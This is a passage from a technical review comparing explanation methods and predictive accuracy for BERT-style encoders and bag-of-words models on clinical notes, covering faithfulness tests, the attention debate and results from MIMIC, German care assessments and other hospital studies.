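All of these figures are correct. Gradients and single deletions measure the effect of a small edit to this note. The other three methods divide up the difference between this note and an empty one, and they assign the same values to two models that work in opposite ways. Because each word gets only one number, a clinician who sees 0.5 for "sepsis" and 0.5 for "septic" can't tell whether removing one would halve the score, reduce it to zero or leave it unchanged.

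Some methods therefore score pairs of words or phrases. *Evaluating Input Feature Explanations through a Unified Diagnostic Evaluation Framework* (Sun, Atanasova and Augenstein, 2024) compared them with single-word scores on two models, including BERT, and two non-clinical tasks. Pairs of phrases were the most useful to a second network trained to predict the original model's answers. But removing the top-ranked words changed the model's prediction more often when the ranking came from single-word scores.

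### Testing an explanation by deleting words

When two methods explain an encoder's prediction differently, there are no known true contributions to check them against, so researchers mostly rely on deletion tests. *Comprehensiveness* measures how far the output falls when they remove the words that the explanation ranks highest, and *sufficiency* measures how far it falls when they keep only those words. If the explanation is faithful, the first fall should be large and the second small.

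A common version of comprehensiveness removes the words one by one, from the most important down, and averages the fall over all $N$ steps:

$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} \left[f(x) - f(x \text{ without its top } i \text{ words})\right]$$

*Normalized AOPC* (Edin, Motzfeldt and colleagues, 2024) identifies a flaw in this score by applying it to two linear models that each use four words. Both models output 1 when all four words are present. The explanations give each word's true contribution, so they are perfectly faithful for both models.

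| Contributions | Fall after removing 1, 2, 3 and 4 words | Comprehensiveness |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4, 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 | 0.4, 0.7, 0.9, 1.0 | 0.75 |
| 0.7, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | 0.7, 0.9, 1.0, 1.0 | 0.90 |

The second explanation scores higher only because the second model relies on fewer words. A hospital therefore cannot use this test to determine whether a bag-of-words model or an encoder has the more faithful explanations. If a bag-of-words model spreads its weight over many words, its explanation could score lower than that of an encoder that relies on three words, even though the bag-of-words explanation is exact.

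Encoders also differ in the highest faithfulness score that any ranking of the words can reach. On short restaurant and shop reviews, this maximum averaged about 0.3 for one model and 0.8 for another, so a score of 0.25 would be excellent for the first and poor for the second. Edin and colleagues counted eleven studies at leading conferences that had compared models without allowing for this. They propose rescaling each score between the lowest and highest that the model could get on that text. Rescaling often changed which model came out as more faithful, but it rarely changed the order of the explanation methods within one model, so comparing methods on a single encoder is reasonably safe. The rescaling took about ten minutes per 512-token text.

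A second problem is that deletion tests, like LIME and SHAP, run the model on text with words removed. If the output falls when words are deleted, the words may have mattered, or the text may have become too unusual for the model. *Are self-explanations from Large Language Models faithful?* (2024) states that the test works only if the model interprets masked words correctly. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) defines an attribution as faithful only if it predicts the effect of changing the input and the model was trained on inputs changed in that way. Few fine-tuned clinical encoders would meet the second condition. Deletion tests may also favour attribution methods that themselves delete words, since those methods more or less optimise for the test.

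Repetition in clinical text also makes this test difficult to interpret. If a discharge summary mentions heart failure six times and the explanation highlights two of them, removing those two may barely change the output. The explanation would then score poorly even though the highlighted mentions are real evidence.

### The dispute over attention

Attention weights were the first popular explanation for neural models of clinical text. Mullenbach, Wiegreffe and colleagues (2018), in *Explainable Prediction of Medical Codes from Clinical Text*, trained a network to assign diagnosis and procedure codes to MIMIC notes and used its attention weights to pick a snippet of text for each code. A physician rated more of these snippets "highly informative" than of those chosen by logistic regression. This is evidence that the explanations are plausible, but it does not show that the network relied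 on the snippets.

In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) argued against using attention weights to explain predictions. They worked mainly with recurrent networks, an older design that processes text one word at a time, with a single layer of attention on top. Some of their tasks used MIMIC notes. The attention weights often correlated only weakly with gradient-based scores. They could also replace the weights for a given text with very different ones and get almost the same prediction. A picture of the attention hardly explains a prediction if the network would make the same one with its attention on "the" instead of "chest pain".

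Wiegreffe (a co-author of the 2018 coding study) and Pinter replied the same year in *Attention is not not Explanation*. They objected that the substitute weights belonged to no trained model, since Jain and Wallace had changed them for one text at a time and left the rest of the network unchanged. Wiegreffe and Pinter instead trained whole networks to reproduce the original's predictions with different attention. They then gave each set of weights to a simpler model that processed words without their context. This model predicted better with the original weights than with the substitutes, so the learned weights did carry information about which words mattered. They also argued that a second explanation doesn't disqualify the first unless explanations must be unique.

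The two sides were partly answering different questions. Jain and Wallace showed that attention weights don't establish why a network gave its answer, and Wiegreffe and Pinter showed that the weights aren't arbitrary. The first point matters more to a clinician who wants to check a prediction. It also applies more strongly to BERT, because BERT mixes the vectors several times before the last layer weighs them. Mumuni and Mumuni cite several later studies that concluded that standard attention methods can't give true explanations.

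### Results on clinical encoders

Medical coding provides the best recent evidence, because professional coders have marked the passages that justify each code in some MIMIC records. In *An Unsupervised Approach to Achieve Supervised-Level Explainability in Healthcare Records*, Edin, Borgholt and colleagues (2024) trained an encoder-based coding model ten times from different random starting points. They compared several explanation methods with the coders' evidence in 61 discharge summaries. The table gives the results for the standard model. F1 combines the share of the method's highlighted tokens that the coders also marked with the share of the coders' marked tokens that the method highlighted, and 100% is a perfect match.

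| Method | F1 | Standard deviation over ten runs | Codes with nothing highlighted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 36.6% | 5.3 | 21.1% |
| Gradient times input | 31.6% | 1.2 | 9.5% |
| Integrated gradients | 31.9% | 3.2 | 5.2% |
| Attention × gradient times input | 41.5% | 3.2 | 3.0% |

The attention and gradient methods often ranked different tokens highest and seldom made the same mistakes, so Edin and colleagues tried multiplying their scores. The combined method did better than attention alone on both deletion tests, comprehensiveness and sufficiency. Compared with gradient times input, it did better on comprehensiveness and slightly worse on sufficiency.

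The ten models had the same design and training data, but their attention explanations matched the coders' evidence to very different degrees. Edin and colleagues traced much of this variation to punctuation and other tokens without letters or digits, which make up 32.2% of all tokens but only 5.8% of those in the coders' evidence. The runs that gave these tokens the most attention had the worst explanations. Edin and colleagues suggest this is probably because the encoder stores information about nearby words in the vectors of uninformative tokens. By the last layer, the vector at a comma may contain information about the diagnosis that came before it. High attention on that comma could then describe the last layer correctly but be useless to a reader. Setting the attention scores of these tokens to zero raised the F1 of the explanations from 36.5% to 40.2%.

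*Evaluation and LLM-Guided Learning of ICD Coding Rationales* (Li, Schlegel and colleagues, 2025) ran deletion tests on attention in three coding models. When only the 200 tokens with the most attention were kept, 11–16% of the text, the precision of the encoder-based model fell by about 10% on the 50 most common codes and 25% on the full set. The model therefore kept much of its performance with a small part of the note. When the highlighted tokens were removed instead, the encoder-based model lost less than an older network without pretraining. Li and colleagues suggest that pretraining helps the encoder use the remaining text. If so, the highlighted words were enough for many codes but not necessary, as in $f_{\text{either}}$. But this result also compares different models, so it has all the problems that Edin's linear example showed.

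The highlighted tokens overlapped little with the evidence that human annotators marked, with an F1 of only 4.3%. The length of the lists may partly explain the low score. The annotators marked roughly 13 tokens per code, so if each code gets its own list of 200, even a list that contained all 13 would score only about 12%. Gemini 2-Flash, a general-purpose language model that Li and colleagues asked to find the evidence for each code, reached 30.1%. But its highlights don't explain the coding model's predictions, because Gemini had no information about how that model reached them. A hospital that displayed these highlights next to the coding model's output would be offering the kind of plausible but unfaithful explanation that Jacovi and Goldberg warned about.

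Rough highlights may be enough for a coder who only needs to find the right passage. Beckh and colleagues applied the combined method from Edin's study and found that, for the best model, the highlights included at least one correct token in about 80% of cases, though exact matches were much rarer. In about half of the cases with no correct token, the highlighted words still meant the same as the marked evidence, such as another mention of the same condition. The models were also more often wrong about a code when the explanation contained few words, so a short explanation could be a useful warning sign.

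Evidence from outside medical coding also favours gradient-based methods over raw attention. *A Practical Guide Towards Interpreting Time-Series Deep Clinical Predictive Models* (2026) tested models that used MIMIC-IV patients' measurements over time instead of text. Attention weighted by gradients was the most faithful method across models and tasks. Integrated gradients was nearly as faithful but about 15 times slower. In *Integrating attention into explanation frameworks for language and vision transformers* (2025), SHAP did consistently well and attention alone was notably weaker. No method has been best in every comparison, but there is now little reason to show clinicians raw attention weights.

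### Meaning in context, without a fixed rule

The main advantage over a list of coefficients is that a word's score can differ between notes. In an encoder, "fever" could lower the predicted risk of infection after "denies" and raise it after "has", and a good attribution would show this. Bakumenko and colleagues join a negating word to the word after it before displaying the results, so a clinician sees "denies pain" as one item. Among the phrases that raised the predicted risk of death were "poor prognosis" and "opacification" (a cloudy area on a scan), while "transfer to step-down" (a move to a less intensive ward) lowered it. These phrases are much closer to clinical findings than single words are.

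Bakumenko and colleagues also drop common words from the display, keep only the largest value when a word is repeated, and hide anything below a fifth of the top score. As a result, the displayed scores no longer add up to the difference between the model's output for the text and its output for the baseline, as the full set of integrated gradients scores does.

Even a complete list of attributions is less exact than the contributions in a linear model over raw word counts. In $f_{\text{either}}$, integrated gradients and SHAP both give "sepsis" 0.5, although deleting the word doesn't change the output. To find out what an encoder would predict without a word, one has to delete the word and run the encoder again, which is easy for one word but has to be repeated for every note.

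An encoder also has no single rule for "hospice" that a hospital could check once. Lyu and colleagues computed integrated gradients for all the tokens in their test patients' notes and listed the highest. Such a list depends on which patients are in the sample, and averaging can hide how a word's effect changes with context, which is what makes an encoder useful. If "fever" scores +0.4 in half the notes and −0.4 in the other half, its average is 0, the same as for a word the model ignores. Averaging only the positive scores, as Şerbetci and colleagues did in the German care-assessment study, would omit the notes in which "fever" scores −0.4.

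Auditing is harder for the same reason. An encoder has no weight on "asthma" that the doctors in the pneumonia example could have found and set to zero. An auditor could probably still find the problem by running the encoder on pairs of notes that differ only in whether they mention asthma, but would first have to think of testing for asthma.

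## How much accuracy the encoder adds

An encoder is harder to audit than a list of word weights. A hospital might accept that if the encoder predicted much better, but the evidence that it does is weak. When researchers properly train both kinds of model on the same notes to predict a future event, such as death or readmission, the encoder's AUROC is usually no more than about 0.03 higher or lower than the bag-of-words model's. A lead of 0.01 means that the better model correctly orders one more pair of patients in every 100. Encoders have a clearer lead at working out what a short text states.

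### Four tasks from one hospital

McInerney and colleagues compared the two kinds of model on all four of their MIMIC tasks. They fine-tuned Clinical BERT, a different encoder from Huang's ClinicalBERT, though both were trained on MIMIC notes. They also trained logistic regressions on TF-IDF values with four vocabulary sizes. The table gives AUROCs with 95% confidence intervals. The phenotype figures are averages over 28 labels, and the X-ray report figures are averages over 12.

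| Model | Readmission | Death in hospital | Phenotypes | X-ray labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clinical BERT | 0.661 ± 0.019 | 0.874 ± 0.025 | 0.820 ± 0.024 | 0.991 ± 0.008 |
| 30,000 words | 0.694 ± 0.019 | 0.872 ± 0.024 | 0.830 ± 0.024 | 0.952 ± 0.013 |
| 1,000 words | 0.668 ± 0.019 | 0.863 ± 0.025 | 0.813 ± 0.025 | 0.952 ± 0.014 |
| 100 words | 0.613 ± 0.020 | 0.787 ± 0.031 | 0.697 ± 0.030 | 0.881 ± 0.027 |
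| 30 words | 0.573 ± 0.020 | 0.692 ± 0.034 | 0.624 ± 0.031 | 0.760 ± 0.033 |

BERT and the 30,000-word model perform almost equally well on death and phenotypes, and the word model scores 0.033 higher on readmission. The slight overlap between the two readmission intervals doesn't show that this lead is due to chance. Patients who are hard for one model to rank tend to be hard for the other too, so testing the difference directly would be more sensitive than comparing two separate intervals. The word model achieved these results even though McInerney and colleagues left its logistic regression at the default settings.

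The X-ray reports are the exception, with BERT leading on all 12 labels. It puts 0.9% of pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.8% for the word model. Its lead is only 0.012 for fractures but 0.061 for pneumonia. One likely reason is that radiologists often write "pneumonia" to rule it out or raise it as a possibility, so the word alone doesn't determine the label. Expanding the word model's vocabulary from 1,000 to 30,000 words didn't help on this task, which also suggests that the model lacked context rather than vocabulary.

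A smaller vocabulary makes the list of weights quicker to read but lowers the model's scores. At five seconds a word, a clinician could read 1,000 weights in about an hour and a half, compared with more than 40 hours for 30,000. Cutting the list to 1,000 words lowers the score by 0.026 on readmission, 0.017 on phenotypes and 0.009 on death, which still leaves the model roughly level with BERT on all three. A list of 100 words takes eight minutes to read, but it lowers the score by between 0.07 and 0.13 on every task. McInerney and colleagues simply limited the size of the vocabulary, so the loss might be smaller if lasso picked the 100 words for one particular outcome.

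### Readmission, with the opposite result

Huang and colleagues introduced ClinicalBERT in 2019 and reported that it predicted readmission better than a bag-of-words model, a ridge-penalised logistic regression over the 5,000 most frequent words. With notes from the first 24 to 48 hours of a stay, ClinicalBERT had an AUROC of 0.674 and the word model 0.648. With notes from up to 72 hours, the figures were 0.672 and 0.654. The standard deviations over five runs were 0.029 to 0.039, larger than either gap.

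To limit false alarms, Huang and colleagues also measured what share of readmissions each model could catch if 80% of its alarms had to be correct. With discharge summaries, ClinicalBERT caught 24.2% and the word model 21.7%, with standard deviations of 11 and 12 percentage points.

Neither model's alarms would be correct 80% of the time on a real ward. Only 2,963 of the 45,321 admissions in the cohort (6.5%) led to a readmission, yet both models had an area under the precision-recall curve (AUPRC) of about 0.7. A random ranking has an AUPRC equal to the share of positive cases, and a model with an AUROC of about 0.7 could hardly reach an AUPRC of 0.7 unless roughly half of the test cases were readmissions. If the test sets were balanced in this way, the ratio of four correct alarms to each false one at 80% precision would fall to $4 \times 2{,}963/42{,}358 \approx 0.28$ in the full cohort,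 and about 22% of alarms would be correct.

McInerney and colleagues took their readmission task and its preprocessing from Huang and colleagues, so the disagreement must come from the models or from details of the training. Vocabulary size probably explains part of it. In McInerney's experiments, expanding the vocabulary from 1,000 to 30,000 words raised the AUROC for readmission by 0.026, as much as ClinicalBERT's lead on the earliest notes. Pretraining doesn't explain the word model's win, because the encoder that McInerney and colleagues used had probably already seen the test patients' notes, which should have helped it if anything. Huang and colleagues kept those notes out of pretraining.

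### A linear model that matched BERT

*Predicting Clinical Events Based on Raw Text* (Roussinov, Conkie and colleagues, 2022) makes the strongest case for neural models. The study used MIMIC-III discharge summaries to predict readmission and death over periods from a week to a year. Its ten targets had between 1,109 and 10,565 positive cases each. The baseline was a logistic regression over raw counts of every word that occurred in at least ten documents. Clinical BERT beat it on every target, by a statistically significant 0.024 to 0.031.

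However, a much simpler model did as well as BERT. It learns a vector for each word and each two- or three-word phrase, averages the vectors over the whole summary and passes the average to a single final layer.

| Model | Readmission in 30 days | Death in 30 days | Average over ten targets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word counts | 0.713 | 0.845 | 0.778 |
| Averaged word and phrase vectors | 0.743 | 0.875 | 0.806 |
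| Clinical BERT | 0.741 | 0.876 | 0.806 |

Roussinov and colleagues class the averaging model as a deep neural model, but it is actually a linear model over phrase counts. If $c_j$ is the count of phrase $j$, $v_j$ its vector, $N$ the total number of words and phrases in the summary and $w$ the weights of the final layer, then the score (apart from a constant) is

$$w \cdot \frac{1}{N}\sum_j c_j v_j = \sum_j \frac{c_j}{N}\,(w \cdot v_j)$$

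After training, $w \cdot v_j$ is a fixed coefficient for each phrase, so anyone can list these coefficients and read them like the weights of a bag-of-words model.

The advantage over plain word counts seems to come almost entirely from the phrases. When Roussinov and colleagues restricted the averaging model to single words, its AUROC fell by 3.2% on average, from 0.806 to about 0.78, the same level as the word counts. Their results show that single words miss something useful in discharge summaries, but not that a hospital needs an encoder to capture it, as long as the hospital can accept the longer list of weights that phrases bring.

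### Long notes and short windows

These summaries averaged about 2,000 tokens, and BERT can process only 512 at once. Roussinov and colleagues therefore split each summary into pieces and fed BERT's output for each piece, in order, into a small recurrent network. Averaging the outputs instead lowered the AUROC by 2%, and taking the maximum of each output number across the pieces lowered it by 15%.

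They also tested models on only part of each summary. For death within 30 days, BERT's AUROC was 0.876 on the whole summary, 0.849 on the last 512 tokens and 0.827 on the first 512. Word counts over the whole summary reached 0.845, which is better than BERT on the first 512 tokens. For readmission within 30 days, word counts beat an encoder that read only the beginning or only the end. A researcher who lets the software cut off each note at 512 tokens could easily conclude that encoders perform poorly on the task.

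When both models were given only the last 512 tokens, however, BERT beat the averaging model on all ten targets, by up to 0.067. A long summary usually repeats the important facts in several forms, so a model that misses the meaning of one sentence can still pick up the fact elsewhere. A short extract gives it fewer chances to do so. This can't fully explain BERT's lead, because the lead shrank to less than 0.01 on average when the extracts came from random places in the summary.

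Hornstein, Lueken and colleagues (2025) found a similar effect of length in *Predicting Satisfaction With Chat-Counseling at a 24/7 Chat Hotline for the Youth*. They predicted whether 2,609 young people in Germany had found a counselling chat helpful. The chats averaged 1,889 tokens. During development, two encoders with a 512-token limit had AUROCs of 0.58 and 0.59, while a Longformer with an 8,192-token limit reached 0.69. On 522 later chats, the Longformer scored 0.68 and an ensemble of decision trees using TF-IDF values scored 0.69, a difference well within chance. In development, the trees had scored 0.70 and a logistic regression on the same kind of features had scored 0.66, so the TF-IDF model's accuracy came partly from using trees instead of a linear model with simple weights.

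Equally direct tests of the newest long-context clinical encoders are hard to find. Lee and colleagues compared Clinical ModernBERT with five other encoders. *BioClinical ModernBERT* (2025), which introduced a rival encoder, also compared it with other encoders. It also reports that Clinical ModernBERT was trained on sequences of only 128 tokens, which may limit its ability to connect distant parts of a note even though it accepts 8,192.

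Bakumenko and colleagues fine-tuned Clinical ModernBERT on full-length notes to predict death in intensive care. Its AUROC of 0.876 is close to the 0.872 of McInerney's 30,000-word model, but the comparison is rough because the two studies selected patients differently. In Bakumenko's study, the fine-tuned encoder had an AUPRC of 0.526, compared with 0.450 for a convolutional network trained directly on the notes and 0.420 for a logistic regression on the frozen encoder's output.

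### A million short notes

Triage notes in the emergency departments of the Mount Sinai Health System in New York have a median of 19 words, so length was not an obstacle there. In *Traditional Machine Learning, Deep Learning, and BERT (Large Language Model) Approaches*, Patel, Timsina and colleagues (2024) used data on 1,391,988 adults to predict from these notes who would be admitted to hospital. They trained the models on patients from four hospitals and tested them on patients from a fifth, in Queens.

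| Patients used for training | 10,000 | 100,000 | About 1,000,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bio-Clinical-BERT | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.85 |
| Logistic regression over TF-IDF | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.84 |

The encoder should do well with short notes and plenty of data, but it led by only 0.01 each time. The test sets were a fifth of the size of the training sets. A gap of 0.01 could be due to chance with 2,000 test patients, but that is unlikely with 200,000. Because of rounding, however, the actual gap in the largest test could be anywhere from almost zero to almost 0.02. The same result can be described more favourably to the encoder, since BERT needed 100,000 patients to reach 0.84 and the word model reached it with a million.

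The words most strongly linked to admission help explain why the gap is so small. They include "sent", "home", "weakness", "SOB" (shortness of breath) and "BIBA" (brought in by ambulance). The odds of admission were 3.6 times as high for patients whose notes contained "weakness". Most of these words mean much the same in any triage note, so an encoder gains little from reading the words around them. Admission also depends on information not yet available at triage, such as later test results, which no model can recover from 19 words.

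With a million training patients, Patel and colleagues' BERT model caught 39% of admissions, with false alarms for 4% of the other patients. Their word model caught 71%, with false alarms for 20%. The two models were working at different alarm thresholds, so the higher catch rate doesn't show that the word model is better at finding admissions. Lowering BERT's threshold would catch more admissions but also cause more false alarms.

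### Too few cases

The largest recent difference in accuracy favours word counts, but it mostly reflects how the encoder was trained. *Resource-Conscious Modeling for Next-Day Discharge Prediction Using Clinical Notes* (Cho, Sutari and colleagues, 2026) used 2,000 notes written after spine surgery at one Californian hospital to predict which patients would go home the next day. A logistic regression over 5,000 words and word pairs had an AUROC of 0.79, an ensemble of decision trees over the same features had 0.80, and fine-tuned Bio_ClinicalBERT had 0.56.

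Cho and colleagues fine-tuned that encoder with a single pass over a 10% sample, which is at most 200 notes. Only about 35 of those would have come from patients who went home the next day. An AUROC near chance is unsurprising after so little training. The frozen version of the encoder is a somewhat fairer comparison because its classifiers could use the whole training set, but it reached only 0.65 at best. The word models were also at a disadvantage, because Cho and colleagues removed discharge-related terms from their input but not from the encoders'. The study is good evidence that word counts work well with limited resources, but it provides only weak evidence about how a well-trained encoder would perform.

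*Heterogeneity of diagnosis and documentation of post-COVID conditions in primary care* had even fewer cases. Physicians read 5,000 notes and found only 50 related to lasting effects of COVID-19. Decision trees over TF-IDF values had an AUROC of 0.757 (95% confidence interval 0.585 to 0.905). A transformer had an AUROC of 0.351, which is worse than guessing. It had most likely fitted chance patterns in the training notes.

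Pretraining is supposed to make up for a lack of examples, so small datasets don't always favour word counts. Li, Yuan and colleagues (2022), in *When BERT meets Bilbo*, classified Chinese descriptions of patients' symptoms by disease, using one collection with 805 diseases and another with 44. The descriptions averaged about 30 words. Across all diseases, BERT beat linear models trained on TF-IDF values at every training set size. It lost only on diseases with one or two training texts, and only to linear models whose features the researchers had enriched with synonyms. Almost every word in these texts describes the patient's symptoms. Having few positive cases is probably a bigger problem when the notes are long and only a small part of them is relevant to the outcome.

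### Large language models

Larger models have not added much accuracy so far, although the published tests lag well behind the models now available. In *Benchmarking LLMs for Predictive Applications in the Intensive Care Units*, Malhotra, Devadiga and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the frozen outputs of several models to predict from intensive-care notes whether a patient would develop signs of shock. The best AUROC was 0.61 with Llama 8B, 0.65 with Mistral 7B and 0.68 with GatorTron, an encoder trained on clinical text. A logistic regression over Word2Vec and Doc2Vec, two older methods that give each word or document a fixed vector, reached 0.75. The data included only 87 positive cases, so the order of the models could easily change with another sample.

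Language models have also given poor results when asked for the prediction directly, without training on the task. In *Predicting Post-Traumatic Epilepsy from Clinical Records using Large Language Model Embeddings* (2026), GPT-5.2 had an AUROC of 0.589 when asked which patients would develop epilepsy after a head injury. Classifiers trained on language-model embeddings of the same records did better. A model that hasn't been trained on a hospital's outcomes has no data from that hospital on how strongly each detail in a record predicts them, and interpreting the text better doesn't by itself provide that information.

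### When context matters most

Context should matter most when the answer is in the text but depends on how the clinician phrased it. This is true of the X-ray labels and of the reasons doctors in Oxfordshire type when prescribing an antibiotic. In *Transformers and large language models are efficient feature extractors*, Yuan, Yoon and colleagues (2025) trained models to sort these reasons into 11 categories, such as urinary or respiratory infection. Fine-tuned Bio+Clinical BERT had an F1 of 0.97, compared with 0.86 for decision trees over counts of short strings of letters. A fine-tuned GPT-3.5 scored 0.95, and GPT-4 without any training examples scored 0.71.

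The entries are full of misspellings ("c. dififcile") and rare terms such as "Ludwig's angina", a deep infection of the mouth and neck. Yuan and colleagues trained on the 4,000 most common entries and tested on a random sample, which would include wordings absent from training. A pretrained encoder may already represent a term like "Ludwig's angina" much as it does other neck infections, even if the term is not among those 4,000 entries. The encoder's advantage looks smaller when measured by AUROC, with the same two models scoring 0.99 and 0.96, a gap of 0.03 instead of 0.11.

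Researchers can sometimes add the relevant context to a linear model by including phrases as features. Sumsion, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *Identification of Patients With Congestive Heart Failure From the Electronic Health Records*, had people read 2,800 notes from two Boston hospitals and decide whether the author had affirmed a diagnosis of congestive heart failure (CHF). A logistic regression over counts of selected words and phrases had an AUROC of 0.964. The weight on "CHF" was 2.39, and negative weights on "no CHF" (−0.72), "CHF father" (−1.15) and "CHF mother" (−0.80) partly offset that weight for denials and family history.

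Their encoder, RoBERTa, reached only 0.866, but it was a weak comparison because it had no additional training on clinical text and its weights were kept frozen. The annotators also read notes in which software had highlighted keywords related to heart failure, which may have tied the labels more closely to those words. Still, the result makes sense for a single diagnosis, because there are few common ways to deny heart failure or attribute it to a parent. Nobody could list all the phrases for 11 kinds of infection described in tens of thousands of wordings.

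### Calibration and other hospitals

AUROC doesn't measure calibration, which is how well predicted risks match actual rates, and few of these comparisons checked it. The post-COVID study did, and all of its models had good Brier scores, which are the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome. But a model can get a good Brier score for a rare condition by giving everyone a probability near zero, and the transformer scored best when it classified every patient as negative. The decision trees over TF-IDF values were the best calibrated, although even their probabilities were poor for patients who had the condition.

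Training choices can distort the probabilities from either kind of model. Roussinov and colleagues repeated positive cases until they made up half of the training data, which inflates the predicted risks just as the reweighting by Mahbub and colleagues did. Isotonic regression can correct this by replacing each score with the outcome rate among patients with similar scores, without reversing the order of any two patients. *Revisiting Performance Claims for Chest X-Ray Models Using Clinical Context* (2025) applied it to its best model for predicting X-ray findings from earlier discharge summaries. The method needs only the scores, so it works equally well for word counts and encoders. It makes a linear model slightly harder to explain, because the contributions still add up to the original score, but the sigmoid function no longer converts that score into the displayed probability.

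Evidence on transfer between hospitals is also limited, and most of it comes from hospitals near each other. BERT kept its small lead when Patel and colleagues tested both models at the Queens hospital. When Yuan and colleagues tested their models at a hospital in Banbury, about 30 miles from Oxford, the encoder had an F1 of 0.98 and the decision trees 0.84. The encoder's lead grew from 0.11 to 0.14, as one might expect if pretraining helps with unfamiliar wording. Sumsion and colleagues tested their linear model in both directions between the two Boston hospitals and got AUROCs of 0.927 and 0.968. Both are higher than the 0.797 to which Ong and colleagues' word-count model for strokes dropped, perhaps because "CHF" means the same thing in both Boston hospitals.

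A hospital can run this comparison on its own notes, and training the models takes little time or money. Yuan and colleagues trained Bio+Clinical BERT on the 4,000 antibiotic entries in less than five minutes on one graphics processor, and trained the decision trees in six seconds. Patel and colleagues paid about $80 for cloud computing to train their encoder. Labelling enough local cases to test the models properly will usually cost far more.

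## What people learn from the two kinds of explanation

If two models predict about equally well, a hospital might prefer the one whose explanations teach its staff more. Finding out which one does requires testing what people learn from them. The largest comparison on care records is a German study by Şerbetci and colleagues, who explained a linear model and a BERT model trained on the same 72,680 applications for long-term care benefits. They wanted to know which circumstances lead to a high rating of care need and whether the assessors' official criteria had missed any.

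### Care assessments in Germany

For each application, an assessor scores six areas of daily life, such as mobility and cognitive skills, and a weighted sum of the scores gives the overall level of care need. The models predicted the six scores and the overall level from the assessor's written notes. The linear model used TF-IDF values for phrases of one to three words. The encoder was medbert.de, a BERT model for German clinical text, which processed the notes in overlapping pieces of 512 tokens.

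With the levels merged into three classes, the linear model had an average F1 of 76.1 and BERT had 80.8. BERT led on every task in this version, by 2.5 points for self-sufficiency and by 10.3 for how well people manage their own treatment. With all the original levels, the averages were 58.9 for the linear model and 65.4 for BERT. A BERT model given only the first 512 tokens did worse than the linear model, averaging 50.1 on the original levels.

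BERT's attributions apply to pieces of words in one application, so the researchers had to combine them into a list for the whole dataset. They added up the pieces of each word, averaged the words in each phrase and discarded negative scores. They then ranked the phrases in two ways. The first averaged each phrase's positive scores, which favours rare phrases: one that occurs once and scores 0.9 beats one that scores 0.3 in each of 5,000 applications. The second ranking starts from the total score, which is 0.9 for the first phrase and 1,500 for the second, and multiplies it by

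$$1 - \frac{H_j - H_{\min}}{H_{\max} - H_{\min}}$$

Here $H_j$ is the entropy of phrase $j$'s score across the seven tasks, and the minimum and maximum are over all phrases. A phrase that matters for only one task has an entropy of 0 and keeps its full total, while the total for the phrase spread most evenly over the tasks drops to zero. This method, called homogeneity weighting, works equally well on a linear model's contributions and on the usual product of coefficient and average TF-IDF value.

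One of the study's authors then judged whether each method's top 20 phrases for each of the seven tasks (140 per method) belonged to that task, belonged to another, or were irrelevant.

| Model and ranking | Right task | Irrelevant | Average occurrences of a phrase |
|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, integrated gradients, homogeneity weighting | 0.87 | 0.13 | 3,383 |
| BERT, layer-wise relevance propagation, homogeneity weighting | 0.86 | 0.14 | 6,067 |
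| BERT, integrated gradients, average score | 0.83 | 0.04 | 1 |
| Linear, coefficient × average TF-IDF, homogeneity weighting | 0.75 | 0.24 | 6,429 |
| Linear, coefficient × average TF-IDF | 0.64 | 0.35 | 8,801 |
| Linear, average contribution | 0.58 | 0.35 | 757 |

The best BERT list beats the usual list of linear coefficients by 23 points, but giving the linear phrases the same weighting removes about half of that gap. Differences between a carefully aggregated encoder explanation and a plain coefficient list are therefore partly due to how each list is sorted.

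These ratings measure plausibility, and only one person made them. A phrase counted as correct if it belonged to the right area of life, whether or not it indicated a need for care. In one list from a linear model for cognitive skills, the rater accepted four of the top five phrases, although two of the five were "short-term memory preserved" and "long-term memory preserved". Near-repeats also inflate the scores. BERT's list for the same task included "patchy", "short-term memory patchy" and "long-term memory patchy", which together describe little more than one finding.

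The deletion test, which Şerbetci and colleagues ran only on BERT, ranked the methods differently. For single predictions, F1 fell fastest when they removed the words chosen by layer-wise relevance propagation, with integrated gradients a distant second. F1 was still about 0.35 with every word removed, because the model could use the length of the text. They also deleted words from 500 test applications, following the order of each method's list for the whole dataset. The list from integrated gradients with homogeneity weighting did about as well as a random order, even though people had rated it highest. An expert could find that list sensible and still learn little about what BERT relies on.

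The lists were still useful for their original purpose. The top phrases for overall care need all fell within areas the official assessment already covers, so the researchers found no gap in it. They recommend using both models because the linear model tended to find common phrases and BERT found rarer ones, including a misspelling of the German word for housekeeping. Their main practical complaint was that phrases are laborious to review out of context.

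### Do experts recognise the words?

Clinicians made a similar comparison in *Comparing deep learning and concept extraction based methods for patient phenotyping*, without knowing which model each phrase came from. They rated the top five features for each of ten conditions on a scale from 0 (unrelated) to 3 (a direct indicator). Phrases from a convolutional network, which scores short runs of neighbouring words, averaged 2.44, compared with 1.9 for medical concepts from a random forest. For alcohol abuse, the forest ranked "victim of abuse" above "alcohol abuse". The result suggests that clinicians find the wording of the notes more informative than standardised concept names, although neither model was BERT or a linear model over words. Clinicians also liked longer phrases, which let them tell, for example, that "depression" came from a list of diagnoses when it appeared among other diseases.

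Zhao and colleagues used no human raters and got the opposite order. In their Chinese records, about 80% of the bag-of-words model's top words also appeared in the names of the diagnosis codes, compared with about 75% of the characters to which the encoder gave the most attention. But they chose the top words with a statistical filter before training the classifier, so the list doesn't show which words the trained model weighted most.

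How sensible an encoder's explanation looks also depends on the attribution method. In *Accurate and Reliable Classification of Unstructured Reports on Their Diagnostic Goal*, Rietberg, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) trained models to identify, from 823 Dutch reports, why patients with multiple sclerosis had MRI scans. A radiologist listed the words that were valid reasons for each answer. For the best encoder, SHAP placed 56% of its importance on valid or possibly valid words, compared with 28% for integrated gradients. Integrated gradients did worst here, although it came top in the German ratings.

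The Dutch study also shows how a plausible list of words could mislead a reader. The encoder's accuracy was 0.90 on full reports, 0.89 on only SHAP's top five words, and 0.87 on everything except those five. The five words alone were enough, but the encoder did almost as well without them. A radiologist who recognised all five might wrongly conclude that the prediction would change if they were removed. A logistic regression over TF-IDF values reached an accuracy of 0.89 on the same reports.

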